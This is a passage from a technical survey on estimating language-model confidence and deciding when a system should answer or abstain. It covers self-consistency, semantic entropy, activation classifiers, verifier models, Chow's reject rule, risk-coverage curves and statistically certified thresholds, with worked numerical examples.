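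*ConfidenceBench* better shows how models perform on ordinary questions. Of 15 leading models tested on 200 questions, two had lower (better) Brier scores than the human tester, while several scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger size and more reasoning generally improved results, but newer models were not always better.

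Training can improve stated confidence, at least on familiar material. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about medical images. They gave the model each question in four forms, combining either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered each form ten times, and its share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence. The training also rewarded the model for lowering its confidence when replacing the image with a black one lowered its accuracy. The table compares MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, before and after training on part of OmniMedVQA.

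| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 | 0.219 → 0.111 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 | 0.445 → 0.243 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 | 0.617 → 0.257 |

On OmniMedVQA, the ranking improved greatly while the ECE got slightly worse. A rival method that averages several prompts had an ECE of only 0.050 there but an AUROC of 0.693, because it kept its confidence close to the average accuracy. On the two unfamiliar sets, most of the gain came from removing overconfidence. A constant confidence equal to the trained model's accuracy would have had a Brier score of 0.249 on PMC-VQA, about the same as the model's, and 0.179 on MedXpertQA, much better than the model's. On the hardest set, every method tested had an AUROC close to 0.5,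 the level of chance.

### Judging before answering

A model can also estimate whether it will succeed before it tries. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the probability that they know the answer to a question, called P(IK), for "I know". In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. They had the model attempt each problem five times to find out which ones it could solve, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 when its choice matched those results and −1 otherwise.

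On mathematics problems, the trained Qwen3-4B scored a macro F1 of 0.80. Macro F1 averages how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and how well it identifies those it can't, and a perfect score is 1. Token probability scored 0.76, agreement among five answers 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. All three required the model to write full solutions first, while the trained model used about 151 tokens per decision. On science questions, the trained model scored only 0.64.

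Training a model to assess its own ability can damage that ability. Qwen3-4B kept 13% of its original performance in mathematics when it was trained simply to write the correct label, but kept all of it when trained with reinforcement learning. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if any one of five attempts was right, so a user who receives a single answer to a "solvable" problem may still get a wrong one. The model's output is also a plain choice between solving and delegating, so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

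### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when asked again. An operator can therefore ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence score. Researchers call this self-consistency.

Counting matches is easy with numbers or multiple-choice letters. With free text, the operator must first decide which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and then measures how widely they spread over the groups. Under the rule in *HalluScan* (2026), two answers belong together if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. With *p<sub>k</sub>* as the share of answers in group *k*, the formula is:

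$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k$$

Suppose a model answers "When did the Suez Canal open?" ten times.

| Meaning | Samples | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1869 (correct) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1859 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1867 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 1871 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.09 |

Ten matching answers would give an entropy of zero, and ten conflicting ones would give 2.30. If the model had worded all ten answers differently, entropy calculated over distinct sentences would also have been 2.30, even though six of the answers agree. Semantic entropy also reflects how the wrong answers are distributed, which the 60% agreement rate does not. If all four wrong answers had been 1859, agreement would still be 60%, but the entropy would fall to 0.67.

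The grouping can separate correct answers that don't conflict. "17 November 1869" implies "1869", but "1869" does not imply the exact date, so a strict reading of the rule puts them in different groups. If two of the six correct answers gave the full date, the entropy would rise to 1.47. Entropy is also not a probability, so an operator who wants a probability has to fit a conversion using answers already marked right or wrong.

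The main drawback is having to generate ten answers instead of one. In Ding's data, stopping as soon as the answers agreed cut the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors.

Agreement works well for errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In tests by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy ranked such errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, better than token probability on the same questions. Agreement among eight answers was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's comparison of eight open models. For the two Qwen3 models, with and without reasoning, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other tests.

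Ding reports much worse results from 53 participants on a graduate course, who drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model was wrong in 52% of all cases, so strong agreement made a correct answer only slightly more likely. GPT-4.1-mini did better when it reasoned step by step, and 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. These models are old, and some of the test's answer keys may be wrong. But in a smaller check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers.

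The multiple-choice format explains part of this. Models favour some letters over others, and this habit can be mistaken for agreement on the answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though both figures are rough. Lucky guesses are also indistinguishable from known answers. Althoubi calculates that about half of the small model Gemma-3-12B's correct answers on GPQA Diamond were lucky. If so, no score based on the model's output could have an AUROC above 0.735. Its agreement score reached 0.605.

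### Classifiers that read internal activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers as it writes. A small classifier can learn which activation patterns tend to accompany wrong answers. ACUTE, the method of Subramani and colleagues, averages each layer's activations over all tokens of an answer. It then gives the averages from one layer, or a compressed version of the averages from all layers, to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The confidence score is the forest's estimated probability that the answer is right.

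Scoring an answer adds negligible computing time. With a 30-billion-parameter model, generating an answer took about 16 seconds and scoring it took 0.00007 seconds. The method needs access to the model's internals and a set of marked answers, but on the tool-command task, versions using the activations did better with 25 marked answers than simple recalibration did with 1,000.

On MMLU, ACUTE and ordinary recalibration of the token probabilities both reduced the smoothed calibration error from 0.17 to 0.07. ACUTE did better at deciding which answers to trust or reject. Subramani and colleagues measured this with a utility score averaged over low-risk and high-risk uses, where 1 is perfect, and did not report AUROC. ACUTE scored 0.83 on MMLU, compared with 0.79 for recalibration, and up to 0.88 on tool commands, compared with 0.78. The two methods scored almost the same on summaries.

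These classifiers can lose accuracy on new subjects. Tan and colleagues trained similar ones on either trivia or science questions and tested them on both. Performance usually dropped when the subject changed, and in most cases it dropped more for errors the model repeats every time.

### A second model or a tool

All of these scores come from the model that wrote the answer. Gorbett and Jana have a second model read the answer once and use the probabilities it assigns to the tokens to measure how surprising the answer is. The method needs no answers labelled as correct or incorrect, and neither model has to generate more text. On MMLU, the average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. In the best case, with Qwen2.5-7B reading OLMo-7B's answers, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90. But when Qwen2.5-7B read Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions that came with a supporting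 text, its AUROC was 0.77, against 0.89 for Llama's own token probabilities. The score measures surprise, so it also has to be converted before anyone can treat it as the probability that an answer is correct.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes prover-verifier deliberation, in which one model, the prover, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can each be checked separately. A second model, the verifier, accepts the case, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The prover may then defend its answer or change it. Only answers that the verifier accepts without any change count as high confidence.

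Deliberation between Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier selected 77% of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and took about three calls per question. The answers were right for 84.2% of the selected questions and 52.2% of the rest. A stricter version, in which the verifier had to make at least one challenge, took six calls and selected 65% of the questions, with 89.9% right. Asking Sonnet eight times and keeping only unanimous answers took more calls but did better than the strict version on both measures, selecting 72% of the questions with 91.5% right.

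The reliability of the verdict also depends on what the verifier knows. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the answers the same pair accepted were right less often (15.2%) than those it did not accept (22.3%). With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 59% of the accepted answers were right, against 31% of the others.

For some tasks, a tool can replace the second model. An operator can run generated code against tests, repeat a calculation or look for a claim in a retrieved document. This check does not rely on the model, but it covers only what the tool examines, so code that passes its tests may still fail on a case they don't include.

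### Combining the signals

Since each signal has different weaknesses, it makes sense to combine several. UniCR, presented in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Oehri, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), collects between 8 and 32 measurements per answer. They cover token probabilities, disagreement among samples, the share of the answer's claims that retrieved documents support or contradict, and tool results. A small model trained on graded answers converts these measurements into one probability. If token probabilities are unavailable, UniCR uses the other measurements.

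The answers used to fit such a combination limit how well it generalizes. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on one mathematics test and compared it with agreement alone. The combination raised AUROC by 0.012 when the comparison included that test, but gave no gain on the four others. Applying a fitted combination to a different model family harmed calibration more than ranking. A combination fitted on Gemma-3 and applied to the Olmo-3 models had an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3.

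Combining confidence scores with a formula can make them much worse if its assumptions go unchecked. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to judge whether the court had found a violation in 200 human rights cases, based on the facts of each case. The models scored each paragraph of facts, and Saka merged the scores using two standard rules for combining evidence. ECE rose from 0.158 to 0.457 for Claude and from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5, and AUROC fell slightly for both. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, attributes the damage to one rule's assumption that 89.8% of cases are violations, when the sample contained 50%. The rule applies that assumption to every paragraph, so each paragraph with a neutral score of 50% divides the odds of a violation by almost nine, and a typical case has more than 20 paragraphs. Averaging the scores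 did not cause this damage.

Adding a second model's answers seems more promising than further processing one model's output. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a score based on disagreement both within and between models beats self-consistency across many models and datasets. The gain depends on the models making different errors, which is less likely if they share training data.

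### Errors that repeat every time

If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its agreement is 100%, its semantic entropy is zero, and more samples will not expose the error. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent when the model's standard answer and 15 random samples are all wrong and all mean the same thing. The table gives each method's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, tested separately on self-consistent errors and other errors.

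| Source of the score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy goes from very good to slightly worse than chance. The other methods also get worse, so the weakness is not limited to counting answers.

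Sedoc and colleagues report that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each GPQA Diamond question eight times, its majority answer was wrong on 33 questions. On 12 of those, all eight answers were the same. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but repeated the same wrong answer about as often as smaller models or slightly more often.

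Reasoning reduces a model's mistakes but makes those that remain look more like certainty, because its wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched, and found that reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for instance from 38% to 51% for Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also cut the average share of questions that the models mostly got wrong from 37% to 14%.

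Checking a model's answers with another model helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B repeated an error every time on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B did so. In Ding's smaller multiple-choice sample, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from different companies, were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, when chance would predict about five. The measures differ, since Ding looks only at questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from. A faulty answer key would also produce the pattern Ding found.

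The stricter form of deliberation withheld acceptance from eight of Sonnet's 12 unanimous errors, but also from 27 unanimous answers that were correct. Requiring both unanimity and acceptance raised the share of answers that were correct from 91.5% to 96.3%, while coverage fell from 72% to 54%.

| Source | Access needed | Extra cost | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | Almost none | Measure wording; can reverse after reasoning |
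| P(True) | Probabilities | One short call | The model endorses its own mistake |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | Overconfidence, especially on hard questions |
| Judgement before answering | Weights, for training | Training, then a short decision | Training can damage the model's abilities |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | Text | About 5 to 50 answers instead of one | Misses errors that repeat every time |
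| Activation classifier | Internal state | Marked answers; almost no computing time | Weaker on new subjects |
| Second model | Text; the second model's probabilities in some methods | From one reading to several calls | Shared errors, or a checker that knows too little |
| Tool | Text | One run or search | Covers only what the tool can test |
| Combination | Depends on the parts | All the parts, plus marked answers | Gains disappear on new tests or models |

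## Deciding when to answer: the cost of errors and the risk-coverage curve

The operator of a system has to choose how confident it must be before it answers. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. An 80% chance of being right may be plenty for a film recommendation but far too low for a drug dose.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, analyzed systems that can reject a doubtful pattern and leave it for a rescan or manual inspection.

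Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points, the error penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Abstaining earns nothing, so answering is better only when that average is above zero:

$$p-(1-p)L>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The error penalty *L* is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels out. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.5 when *L* = 1, 0.75 when *L* = 3, and 0.9 when *L* = 9. When *L* = 0, as on tests that don't penalize wrong answers, the threshold is zero and a system should always guess. Chow proved in 1957 that, if the probabilities are correct, no other rule withholds fewer cases than this kind of threshold at the same error rate.

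A system that chooses between two options always gives the more likely one a probability of at least 50%, so it should never abstain when *L* is below 1. With four options, the highest probability is at least 25%, so the system should never abstain when *L* is below one third.

Abstaining usually carries a penalty, which Chow's general formula includes. If each withheld case loses 2 points, perhaps because a specialist has to look at it, the threshold at *L* = 9 falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

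### A worked example

Suppose a system with perfectly calibrated confidence receives 1,000 cases.

| Confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong | Points if answered, at *L* = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 400 | 396 | 4 | +360 |
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 10 | +100 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 | −200 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | −300 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 | −600 |

At *L* = 9 the system should answer the first two groups and withhold the rest, which earns 460 points. Answering everything would lose 640 points. The system should withhold the 80% group even though most of its answers are right, because its 160 right answers would earn only 160 points and its 40 errors would lose 360.

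A lower penalty justifies more answers. The last three columns of the next table give the total score for each penalty.

| Cases answered | Coverage | Selective error rate | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% confidence only | 40% | 1.0% | 392 | 384 | 360 |
| 95% and above | 60% | 2.3% | 572 | 544 | 460 |
| 80% and above | 80% | 6.75% | 692 | 584 | 260 |
| 60% and above | 90% | 10.4% | 712 | 524 | −40 |
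| All | 100% | 16.4% | 672 | 344 | −640 |

The best score is 712 at *L* = 1, 584 at *L* = 3 and 460 at *L* = 9, and each occurs at the coverage that Chow's rule selects.

Withholding the 100 least confident cases removes 70 errors. Going from 600 answers to 400 removes only 10 errors and also withholds 190 correct answers. Chow showed that this pattern holds generally under the optimal rule. As the error rate falls, removing each further error requires withholding more correct answers.

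Calibrated confidence also lets an operator estimate the number of errors without checking any answers. If the system answers 400 cases with a 1% chance of error and 200 with a 5% chance, it should make about 14 errors. Chow derived a general version of this calculation from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (Fukunaga and Kessell, 1972) showed that such an estimate varies less from sample to sample than a count of actual errors. However, the estimate was too low in their simulations when they had to estimate the underlying distributions from data, as designers of real systems do.

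### What overconfidence does to the rule

Now suppose the system reports 99%, 98%, 95%, 92% and 70% for the same five groups, but its true chances of being right have not changed. With the threshold still at 90%, it answers 900 cases and scores −40, which is worse than the zero it would score if it were switched off.

The groups are in the same order as before, so a threshold of 96% would restore the score of 460. An operator can find such a threshold by trying several on a set of marked cases, but it can then no longer be read as the probability that an answer is correct. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which sets thresholds on a language model's own stated confidence, describes them as "empirical operating points, not literal probabilities".

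Poor calibration does harm only when it moves a case across the threshold. If the system reported 91% for the whole 99% group, its decisions at *L* = 9 would be the same. At *L* = 19, where the threshold is 95%, it would wrongly withhold its answers in all 400 cases. A score that works well for one user can therefore fail for another with a different error penalty.

A program may also be more overconfident in some answers than in others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a program is overconfident only when it calls a mole benign, for example, the operator can raise the threshold for that answer alone.

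### When some errors are worse than others

Separate thresholds are also necessary when the probabilities are right but some errors are worse than others. For example, a program that labels scans "clear" or "suspicious" might lose 100 points for a missed cancer, 2 for a false alarm, 1 for asking a specialist and none for a right answer.

| Probability of cancer | Expected cost of "clear" | Expected cost of "suspicious" | Cheapest option |
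| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.99 | Answer "clear" |
| 5% | 5 | 1.9 | Ask the specialist |
| 30% | 30 | 1.4 | Ask the specialist |
| 60% | 60 | 0.8 | Answer "suspicious" |

The program should answer "clear" only if the probability of cancer is 1% or less, and "suspicious" only if it is 50% or more. It should abstain on a scan that it is 95% sure is clear, but answer "suspicious" when it is 60% sure there is cancer. A single confidence threshold of, say, 90% would get both cases wrong.

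Estienne and colleagues give the general procedure. The system first finds the answer with the lowest expected cost, then withholds it if that cost is higher than the cost of withholding. Ordinary confidence, the probability of the most likely answer, is the right number to compare with a threshold only if all errors cost the same.

The best choice of system also depends on how common each type of case is. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as content moderators, which decide whether to flag a post, prompt or reply as harmful. Hu's cost formula is

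$$R=(1-\pi)\,\text{FA}+\pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

where π is the share of harmful items, FA is the share of harmless items that the model flags, Miss is the share of harmful items that it lets through, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The small model OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. If 5% of items are harmful and both errors cost the same, these rates give OLMo the lower cost, at 0.12 against 0.18. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen has the lower cost, at 0.22 against 0.36.

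### The risk-coverage curve

Many operators cannot put a number on *L*. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. Few people could say how much worse a driving error is than an unnecessary handover. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead use the risk-coverage curve, which plots the selective error rate at every level of coverage so that the user can choose the operating point.

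El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the tradeoff formally. For a threshold τ, with *c<sub>i</sub>* as the confidence in case *i* and *e<sub>i</sub>* equal to 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, the two quantities are:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]\qquad
\text{selective error}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge\tau]}$$

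Lowering τ from 1 to 0 traces the curve. In the worked example, the curve starts at 40% coverage with an error rate of 1.0% and rises to 16.4% at full coverage, where it equals the ordinary error rate.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. They assumed that a perfect rule exists and that the system has to find it among a finite number of candidates. The system can guarantee zero errors by answering only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree. The share of cases it leaves unanswered then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, a system that guarantees zero errors may have to withhold every answer, even when the candidates are just straight boundaries between two classes. Real tasks are harder still, because labels contain mistakes and often no rule is perfect.

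A system can keep coverage high while making few errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy. Its error rate on the photographs it answered was 4.9% at 96% coverage, 1.5% at 85% and 0.9% at 79%. Abstaining on about a fifth of the photographs therefore removed most of the errors.

The curve depends on the confidence score as well as on the classifier. On ImageNet, a harder test with many more categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same kind of network at 60% coverage. The error rate was about 10% when they ranked answers by the network's highest output probability, but more than 20% when they ranked them by how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

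Hu's moderators show how much the benefit of abstention can vary. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but they all answered the same roughly 1,400 items.

| Model | Error rate at 100% coverage | At 80% | At 50% | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 0.096 |
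| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 0.300 |

Withholding answers to half of the items cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate by two thirds, but OLMo's by less than a quarter. The two models had almost the same expected calibration error (0.126 and 0.127), so that measure did not predict this difference.

### The area under the curve and its critics

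Researchers comparing many systems usually reduce each curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as the average selective error rate a user would get by picking a coverage level at random. For the worked example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.038, or an average error rate of about 3.8%.

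*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues for AURC over AUROC, the measure of ranking ability. Each withheld case usually needs some expensive alternative. Coverage shows how often that happens, but the curve behind AUROC does not. AURC also works for tasks where answers can be partly wrong, such as outlining a tumor. Being able to choose how error is defined also matters when a condition is rare. If 10 of 1,000 scans show cancer, a program that calls every scan clear misses all 10 cancers but has an error rate of only 1%. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) therefore recommends measures that accept other definitions of error.

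The main objection to AURC is that it gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. A wrong answer at the top of the ranking counts at every level of coverage, and at low coverage there are few other answers to dilute it. In a test of 1,000 cases, an error ranked first adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one ranked in the middle. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this can reverse a comparison. On a standard set of photographs, one method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another, but a worse AURC, because of a handful of confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

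Traub and colleagues replace the selective error rate with the marginal error rate, which divides by all cases, before taking the area. The result, which they call AUGRC, depends only on accuracy and AUROC when answers are simply right or wrong:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc})+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

The worked example has an accuracy of 0.836 and an AUROC of 0.881, so its AUGRC is 0.030. Averaged over all levels of coverage, 3.0% of all cases would receive a wrong answer. Perfect ranking would lower the AUGRC to 0.013, and random ranking would raise it to 0.082. Under AUGRC, an error ranked first counts only twice as much as one ranked in the middle. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

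AUGRC averages every system over the same levels of coverage, so a system cannot lower its AUGRC just by answering less, as it can with a single marginal error rate. This makes AUGRC the better default for comparing methods, especially where some labels are wrong.

Neither area measures overconfidence. The system that reported 92% for answers with a 60% chance of being right has the same curve as the calibrated one, and so the same AURC and AUGRC. Yet at *L* = 9 the overconfident system scores −40 and the calibrated one 460. Estienne and colleagues consider this a major flaw of AURC, and their own measure, ECUAS, is meant to fix it. The criticism is fair if people will read the confidence as a probability, but it matters less if the operator will choose the threshold on marked cases anyway.

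Any average over all coverage levels includes some that nobody would use. In Hu's test, Gemma-2-9B has a lower AURC than Qwen2.5-7B, but both have the same error rate at 50% coverage. For a service that must answer at least 80% of its cases, error rates at lower coverage are irrelevant. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant part of the curve.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found faults in two existing programs for calculating AURC. One put cases with equal confidence in an arbitrary order, which added noise. Such ties are common because many systems give many cases a confidence of exactly 0 or 1. The other program let the error rate drop to zero below the lowest coverage a system could reach, which rewarded scores with few distinct values. The corrected version treats tied cases as one step and extends the error rate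 at the lowest reachable coverage down to zero coverage.

### Why pooling datasets can mislead

A risk-coverage curve drawn from several datasets can look good merely because the system recognizes which dataset is easy. Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions with 5% errors and 500 hard ones with 35% errors, and gives every easy question 95% confidence and every hard one 65%. At 50% coverage the pooled error rate is 5%, compared with 20% for all questions, and the pooled AUROC is 0.73. But within each dataset the confidence is constant, so its AUROC is 0.5, and a user who asks only hard questions would gain nothing from it.

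The remedy is to draw a curve for each dataset as well. Hu made a similar check at 50% coverage by ranking items within each of the seven benchmarks and averaging the results. For four of the six models, the pooled and within-benchmark error rates differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from separating wrong answers from right ones within the same benchmark.

For OLMo, pooling raised the error rate to 24.7%, from 19.3% within benchmarks. Its calibration error ranged from 0.039 on one benchmark to 0.446 on another, so the same confidence meant very different chances of being right. Putting the scores on a common scale does not necessarily help. When Hu gave each benchmark's scores the same average and spread before pooling them, the error rate of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 4.4% to 11.2%.

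Hu's benchmarks contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. On a platform where harmful posts are rare, the curve would look different even if the model behaved the same way on each type of post.

Difficulty also varies within a dataset, and the questions people find hard often differ from those that models get wrong. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros Daval, 2025) notes that language models solve some hard tasks while failing easier ones, so users cannot tell from a question's apparent difficulty whether to trust the answer. The paper proposes combining confidence with measures of difficulty to define a "safe operating area", within which a model either answers correctly or explicitly declines. Adding difficulty can improve the ranking if it carries information that the confidence score lacks. However, "answers correctly" has to mean "answers within a stated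 error rate", because even the answers with 99% confidence in the worked example include four errors.

### What each kind of threshold needs

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* distinguishes three tasks according to whether the operator fixes the cost of abstaining, the coverage or the highest acceptable error rate. These tasks have different requirements for the confidence score.

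Calculating a threshold from costs requires calibrated confidence scores, at least near the threshold, because Chow's rule compares the confidence directly with *L*/(1 + *L*). Without calibration, the operator needs answers already marked right or wrong to find a threshold that works. The calculation should also include the cost of obtaining the score. The method in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* breaks each question into parts and makes extra calls to the model, which is worthwhile only if wrong answers are costly enough.

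When coverage is fixed, the system needs only ranking ability. If specialists can examine 200 of the 1,000 cases in the worked example, the system should send them the 200 with the lowest confidence. The overconfident version would select the same cases. If specialists can examine 300, the system also has to choose 100 of the 200 cases that share a confidence of 80%. Choosing these at random would give an expected selective error rate of 4.9% on the remaining 700. The system can make this selection without marked cases, but estimating the error rate requires either marked cases or calibrated confidence.

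To stay within an error limit and keep coverage high, a system needs to rank its answers well by how likely they are to be correct. Finding the right threshold also requires either calibrated confidence or a set of marked cases. With a limit of 2%, the system in the worked example can answer the 400 cases at 99% and 133 of the 200 at 95%, chosen at random. A threshold that just meets the limit on a small set of marked cases may exceed it on new ones, so an operator who needs assurance that the limit will hold must add a statistical safety margin.

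## Thresholds with statistical guarantees, and what breaks them

A threshold that looked safe on test data can let through too many errors in use, because the operator chose it for its low error rate on that data. Suppose the limit is a 5% error rate and a threshold's true error rate is 8%. If the system answers 100 test cases at that threshold, it has an 18% chance of making five errors or fewer and so appearing to meet the limit. An operator who tries ten such thresholds, each on its own 100 answers, has an 86% chance of finding at least one that appears safe. Thresholds usually share the same test data, which lowers the 86%, but the chosen one still tends to look better than it is.

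Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give an exact example in which a published rule, LEC (linear expectation constraints), exceeds its error limit. LEC picks the loosest threshold at which the errors, plus one added as a precaution, make up no more than the allowed share of the answers. In the example, with 25 marked cases and a limit of 20%, the selective error rate is 20.8%, averaged over all the sets of marked cases an operator might draw.

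### From marked cases to a certified threshold

The remedy is to demand a margin that allows for luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a version called confidence-interval calibration, or CIC:

1. Run the system on cases that played no part in building it, and mark each answer right or wrong. These are the calibration cases.
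2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the marks.
3. At each threshold, calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answers given, with a correction for the number of thresholds.
4. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none passes, this system cannot meet the limit on the evidence of these cases.

The usual choice in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the highest true error rate at which a result this good or better would still have a 5% chance of occurring. For *k* errors in *n* answers, it is the value *u* that solves

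$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The table applies it to the worked example of the previous section, treating the 1,000 cases as calibration cases.

| Cases answered | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | Bound corrected for five thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% confidence only | 4 of 400 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 95% and above | 14 of 600 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
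| 80% and above | 54 of 800 | 6.8% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| 60% and above | 94 of 900 | 10.4% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| All | 164 of 1,000 | 16.4% | 18.5% | 19.3% |

With a limit of 2%, no threshold passes, even though the strictest had an observed error rate of 1%. With a limit of 4%, the correction reduces coverage from 60% to 40%.

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds. Each of the five bounds then has at most a 1% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5%.

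Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. The operator tests the thresholds from strict to loose in an order set beforehand and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, so each test can use the full 5%. In the example, this certifies 60% coverage at a 4% limit. However, a sequence that starts at the strictest thresholds fails at once, because the system answers very few cases there and the upper bound on the error rate is still 95% after a single right answer. *I-CALM* compares Bonferroni with a version of fixed-sequence testing that has several starting points.

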